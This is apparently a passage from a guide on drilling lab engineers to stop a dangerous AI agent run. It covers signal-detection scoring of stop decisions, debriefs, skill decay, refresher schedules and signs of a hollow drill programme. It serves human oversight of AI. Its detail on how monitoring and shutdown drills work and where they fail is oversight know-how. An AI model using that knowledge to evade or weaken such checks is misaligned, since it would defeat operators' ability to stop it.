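To measure speed, the observer records when the engineer acknowledged the page, opened the first piece of evidence, decided, and confirmed that the agent had stopped. The laboratory should keep these times separate from the decision score. Trainees should get the same instructions about speed every time, because people trade speed against accuracy, as Tatel (2023) notes in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*.

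To score information sharing, the observer records when anyone on the team first learned each important fact, when the engineer learned it, and whether the engineer had to ask.

### Sensitivity and bias

Drill results become more useful once a laboratory has many of them, and the easiest way to get them is to replay alerts on a simulated console. Signal detection theory separates two reasons why a team might stop more real incidents. The team may have become better at telling dangerous runs from harmless ones (sensitivity), or it may need less evidence before it stops any run (bias).

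Let R be the share of real incidents the team stops and I the share of innocent runs it stops. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas that amount to:

sensitivity: d′ = z(R) − z(I)

bias: c = −[z(R) + z(I)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Most spreadsheets can calculate it. A sensitivity of 0 means the team can't tell the two kinds of run apart. A negative bias means the team leans towards stopping.

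Suppose a team faces ten real incidents and ten innocent runs before a course, and another ten of each afterwards:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents stopped | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Innocent runs stopped | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Sensitivity | 0.84 − (−0.52) = 1.37 | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 |
| Bias | −0.16 | −0.77 |
| Chance of picking out the dangerous run from a pair | 83% | 77% |

On these figures, missed stops halved only because the team stops runs more readily. A trainer who counted only missed stops would overlook the extra false alarms. If the team's sensitivity had stayed at 1.37, it would have stopped about five harmless runs while stopping nine real incidents, but it stopped six.

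Counting correct decisions doesn't solve the problem. A team that stopped nine real incidents and four innocent runs would get 15 of 20 right, the same score this team got before the course, but it would need less evidence to stop. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes research on AI-assisted decisions for often measuring accuracy and agreement with the AI but not how much evidence people demand. Courses that warn against trusting machines could easily lead people to stop on less evidence, a danger that *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) also raises.

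Low sensitivity isn't always the operators' fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, notes that monitoring is worse when the relevant cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems.

Stopping more readily can still be the right change. With the invented costs used earlier for a needless stop ($200,000) and a missed one ($10 million), stopping one more real incident in ten saves an average of $1 million per real alert. Stopping three more innocent runs in ten costs an average of $60,000 per innocent alert. The team's errors would therefore cost less after the course if more than about one alert in 18 were real, though they would cost even less if the team had kept its sensitivity.

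The best bias depends on how common real incidents are, how much harm each kind of error does, and the team's sensitivity. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the calculation. An operator should be readier to stop the system in a drill where half the alerts are real than on duty, where perhaps one in 20 is real, so a laboratory can't assume that its staff will show the same bias in both. Sensitivity should carry over better if the practice alerts are about as hard to read as those on duty.

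Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar problem in radiology. Different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, partly because they needed different amounts of evidence. The remedy was to read every image with a low threshold, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold. A pause that disrupts little, followed by a careful check before anyone ends the run, works in much the same way.

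### How little 20 alerts can establish

The fall in sensitivity from 1.37 to 1.03 could easily be chance. The usual formula for the uncertainty, which Miller (1996) examines in *The sampling distribution of d'*, gives standard errors of about 0.61 before the course and 0.67 after it. The 95 per cent intervals are about 0.2 to 2.6 before and −0.3 to 2.3 after, and the true change could be anything from a fall of 2.1 to a rise of 1.4. Even the shift in bias isn't statistically significant. The team would have to face about 280 alerts of each kind in each round for a fall of 0.34 to be statistically significant.

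These intervals are approximate. Miller finds that the formula becomes quite accurate only with at least 50 to 100 alerts of each kind. He also finds that the average estimate depends on the number of alerts, so a laboratory should compare rounds of equal size.

Perfect scores cause another problem, because z(1) is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of stops and 1 to the number of alerts, for both real and innocent alerts, so ten stops out of ten count as 10.5 out of 11. Other fixes give different answers when there are few alerts, so the laboratory should choose its method before it sees the results.

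Engineers can also rate how likely each alert is to be dangerous, say from 1 to 6, before they decide. The ratings give more information than a yes or no. The formula for sensitivity assumes that the strength of the evidence varies as much among real incidents as among harmless runs, and the laboratory can use the ratings to check this.

### Running the debrief

Scores show where a team went wrong but seldom why, which is what the 25-minute discussion after the drill is for. One way to run it is:

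1. **Reconstruct what each person knew.** Before anyone speaks, the trainees write down what they knew and believed at minutes 5, 15 and 25. The observer then sets their notes beside the record of events.
2. **Ask why each choice made sense.** "What did you think explained the login?" will get a more useful answer than "Why didn't you check the login?", which invites an excuse.
3. **Compare the choice with the rule.** Given what the engineer knew at that minute, did the card call for a pause, more investigation or a written clearance?
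4. **Reveal the version.** If the trainees haven't already worked out whether the agent was innocent, the director tells them only now, so that the answer can't colour the first three steps.
5. **Agree on one or two changes.** Each needs an owner, a date and a later drill that will test it.

Nobody seems to have tested the delay in step 4 on operators, but it follows from the experiments on outcome bias and needs no extra resources. The delay matters most for a team like A, whose members would otherwise hear that they were right and stop listening. *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, a guide from the US health agency AHRQ, also advises leaders to reinforce what went well.

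Debriefs have better evidence behind them than most parts of a drill. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) pooled 46 samples covering 2,136 people or teams, and found that debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. The paper describes this as an improvement of about 25 per cent. That figure appears to refer to a change in rank rather than a 25 per cent drop in mistakes, since an effect of 0.67 would lift the average performer from the 50th percentile to the 75th.

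Three samples had enormous effects, between 2.8 and 4.7. Without them the average is 0.54. The full set also allows some comparisons:

| Comparison | Average effects |
|---|---|
| With a facilitator, or without | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Objective measures of performance, or subjective ratings | 0.58 and 1.07 |
| With video or similar aids, or without | 0.66 and 0.62 |
| After simulated tasks, or real ones | 0.70 and 0.56 |

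The evidence that a facilitator helps is limited, because only two samples lacked one. The figure of 0.58, from objective measures, is the safest guide for a laboratory, because people may rate themselves or their colleagues generously after a good discussion. The average debrief lasted about 18 minutes, and longer ones showed no clear benefit.

Many of the studies didn't assign people at random, and 29 of the 46 samples compared the same people before and after, so practice may account for some of their improvement. The 17 samples with a separate control group had a similar average effect, which makes this less of a concern. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli included only reviews in which participants worked out lessons for themselves, discussed a specific event, used more than one source of information, and aimed to learn rather than to appraise performance. Their results therefore aren't evidence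 that emailing a team a list of its mistakes would help. QIC-WD's *Umbrella Summary After Action Reviews* (2021) cites a newer meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur (2020), so the 2013 averages shouldn't be treated as final.

### How quickly skills fade

Operators will lose some of what they learn if they don't use it, and most will rarely have to stop a dangerous agent. Arthur and colleagues pooled earlier studies of skill loss in 1998. Tatel reproduces their results, in standard deviations:

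| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | None |
| 1–7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | 1.27 |

(Tatel's text gives the last figure as 1.40.) People presumably don't lose a skill in the second week and regain it by the third month, as the table would suggest. The rows come from different studies of different tasks, and the differences between tasks outweigh the effect of time. Half the results also come from gaps of a week or less, so the table is a poor basis for choosing between refreshers every three months and every six.

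Tatel's own analysis drew on 457 sources and found a steadier decline. On tasks scored for accuracy, the average loss was about 0.5 standard deviations after three months, 0.7 after six and 1.2 after a year. The one-year loss would put the average person at about the 12th percentile of the group's performance at the end of training. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people lose half of their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half of their gains in speed after 13 months.

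Both versions cover only skills that involve movement, whereas an operator's job is mostly reading and judgement. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) found greater losses on tasks that demanded more thought, which suggests that skill at judging alerts could fade faster. It also found greater losses on "closed-loop" tasks, which have a fixed sequence and a definite end, much like the steps for stopping a run.

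Tatel cites a study in which only 5 per cent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in it. A pass mark can exaggerate how much people have forgotten, since someone who forgets one essential step may fail outright, but forgetting one step can matter just as much in an incident.

People relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. In 1906 the psychologist Swift reported that he had practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained himself in 11 days. He was the only subject, but other early studies found the same pattern, so a refresher can probably be much shorter than the original course.

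### How often to practise

For accuracy, Tatel's fitted line starts at a loss of 0.25 and rises by 0.08 a month. If a laboratory is willing to let its average operator lose half a standard deviation, the longest gap between sessions is:

(0.5 − 0.25) / 0.08 = about 3 months

A tolerance of 0.75 would allow about six months. The tolerance is a choice and the line describes physical skills, so three months is only a starting point. Short exercises take little enough effort to hold more often, in case judgement fades faster than physical skills. Full drills take too much effort for that, but their results go out of date when the laboratory changes its tools or handovers.

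| Exercise | Time for each person | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Pause an unimportant real run | 5 minutes | Monthly |
| Three replayed alerts on a simulated console | 30 minutes, with feedback | Monthly |
| Team drill with a debrief | 90 minutes | Every three months |
| Live drill with several teams and executives | Half a day | Yearly, and after a major change in tools or authority |

Taking part in everything would require about 17 hours a year, or roughly 1 per cent of a full-time job. An engineer should do a console session before returning to on-call work after three months away, and the whole team should do one before it starts testing a new type of model.

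Monthly sessions also provide more data than a single drill. If each of eight engineers judges three alerts a month, the team judges 288 in a year. If half of those are innocent, that is enough to estimate the team's sensitivity to within about 0.3 either way. The margin for one engineer, with 36 alerts, is about 0.9, which is too wide for ranking colleagues.

The time since people last practised explained only about 14 per cent of the variation between Tatel's accuracy results. No single interval can be right for every task, and none of these studies tested a shutdown decision. A laboratory could compare intervals itself by randomly assigning half its engineers to console sessions every month and the other half to sessions every three months. It should compare how they handle the first alert after each gap, before any feedback, because their handling of later alerts also reflects what they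 have just relearned.

### Signs of a hollow programme, and what a reviewer should ask to see

A laboratory can hold drills on schedule for years and still be badly prepared. The warning signs below follow from the evidence on training, but no study has shown which best predicts a poor response to a real incident.

| Warning sign | Why it matters | What an outside reviewer should ask to see |
|---|---|---|
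| Staff always know the date | Nobody finds out whether a page reaches an engineer who isn't waiting for it | Times from unannounced drills, including some outside office hours |
| Every alert is dangerous | A team that always presses stop gets a perfect score | The numbers of real and innocent alerts, and how many of each the team stopped |
| Executives never take part | Engineers don't practise resisting a launch deadline, and executives don't practise accepting a stop | Attendance by role, and the decisions executives had to make |
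| The same faults keep coming back | Debriefs produce documents but no repairs | The owner and repair date for each fault, and the later drill that tested the repair |
| Nobody ever fails | The scenarios may be too easy, or the organisers may be rescuing the players | The scenarios, and a record of every hint |
| The same few volunteers take part | Their results don't represent the people on call | The share of the current rota who have practised in the past three months |

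Reviewers should choose which drills to examine, because the laboratory would offer its best. For each drill, they need the observer's notes, the commands people issued and the actions agreed in the debrief, all with names removed. They should also compare response times in drills with those for real alerts, and ask what the laboratory found when it rechecked a sample of dismissed alerts.

A laboratory under pressure to report high scores can write easier drills. Reviewers should therefore give more credit for faults that a laboratory found and fixed than for its pass rate. They could also keep a few scenarios of their own and use them at several laboratories. With the safety controller's agreement, they could choose when the page goes out.
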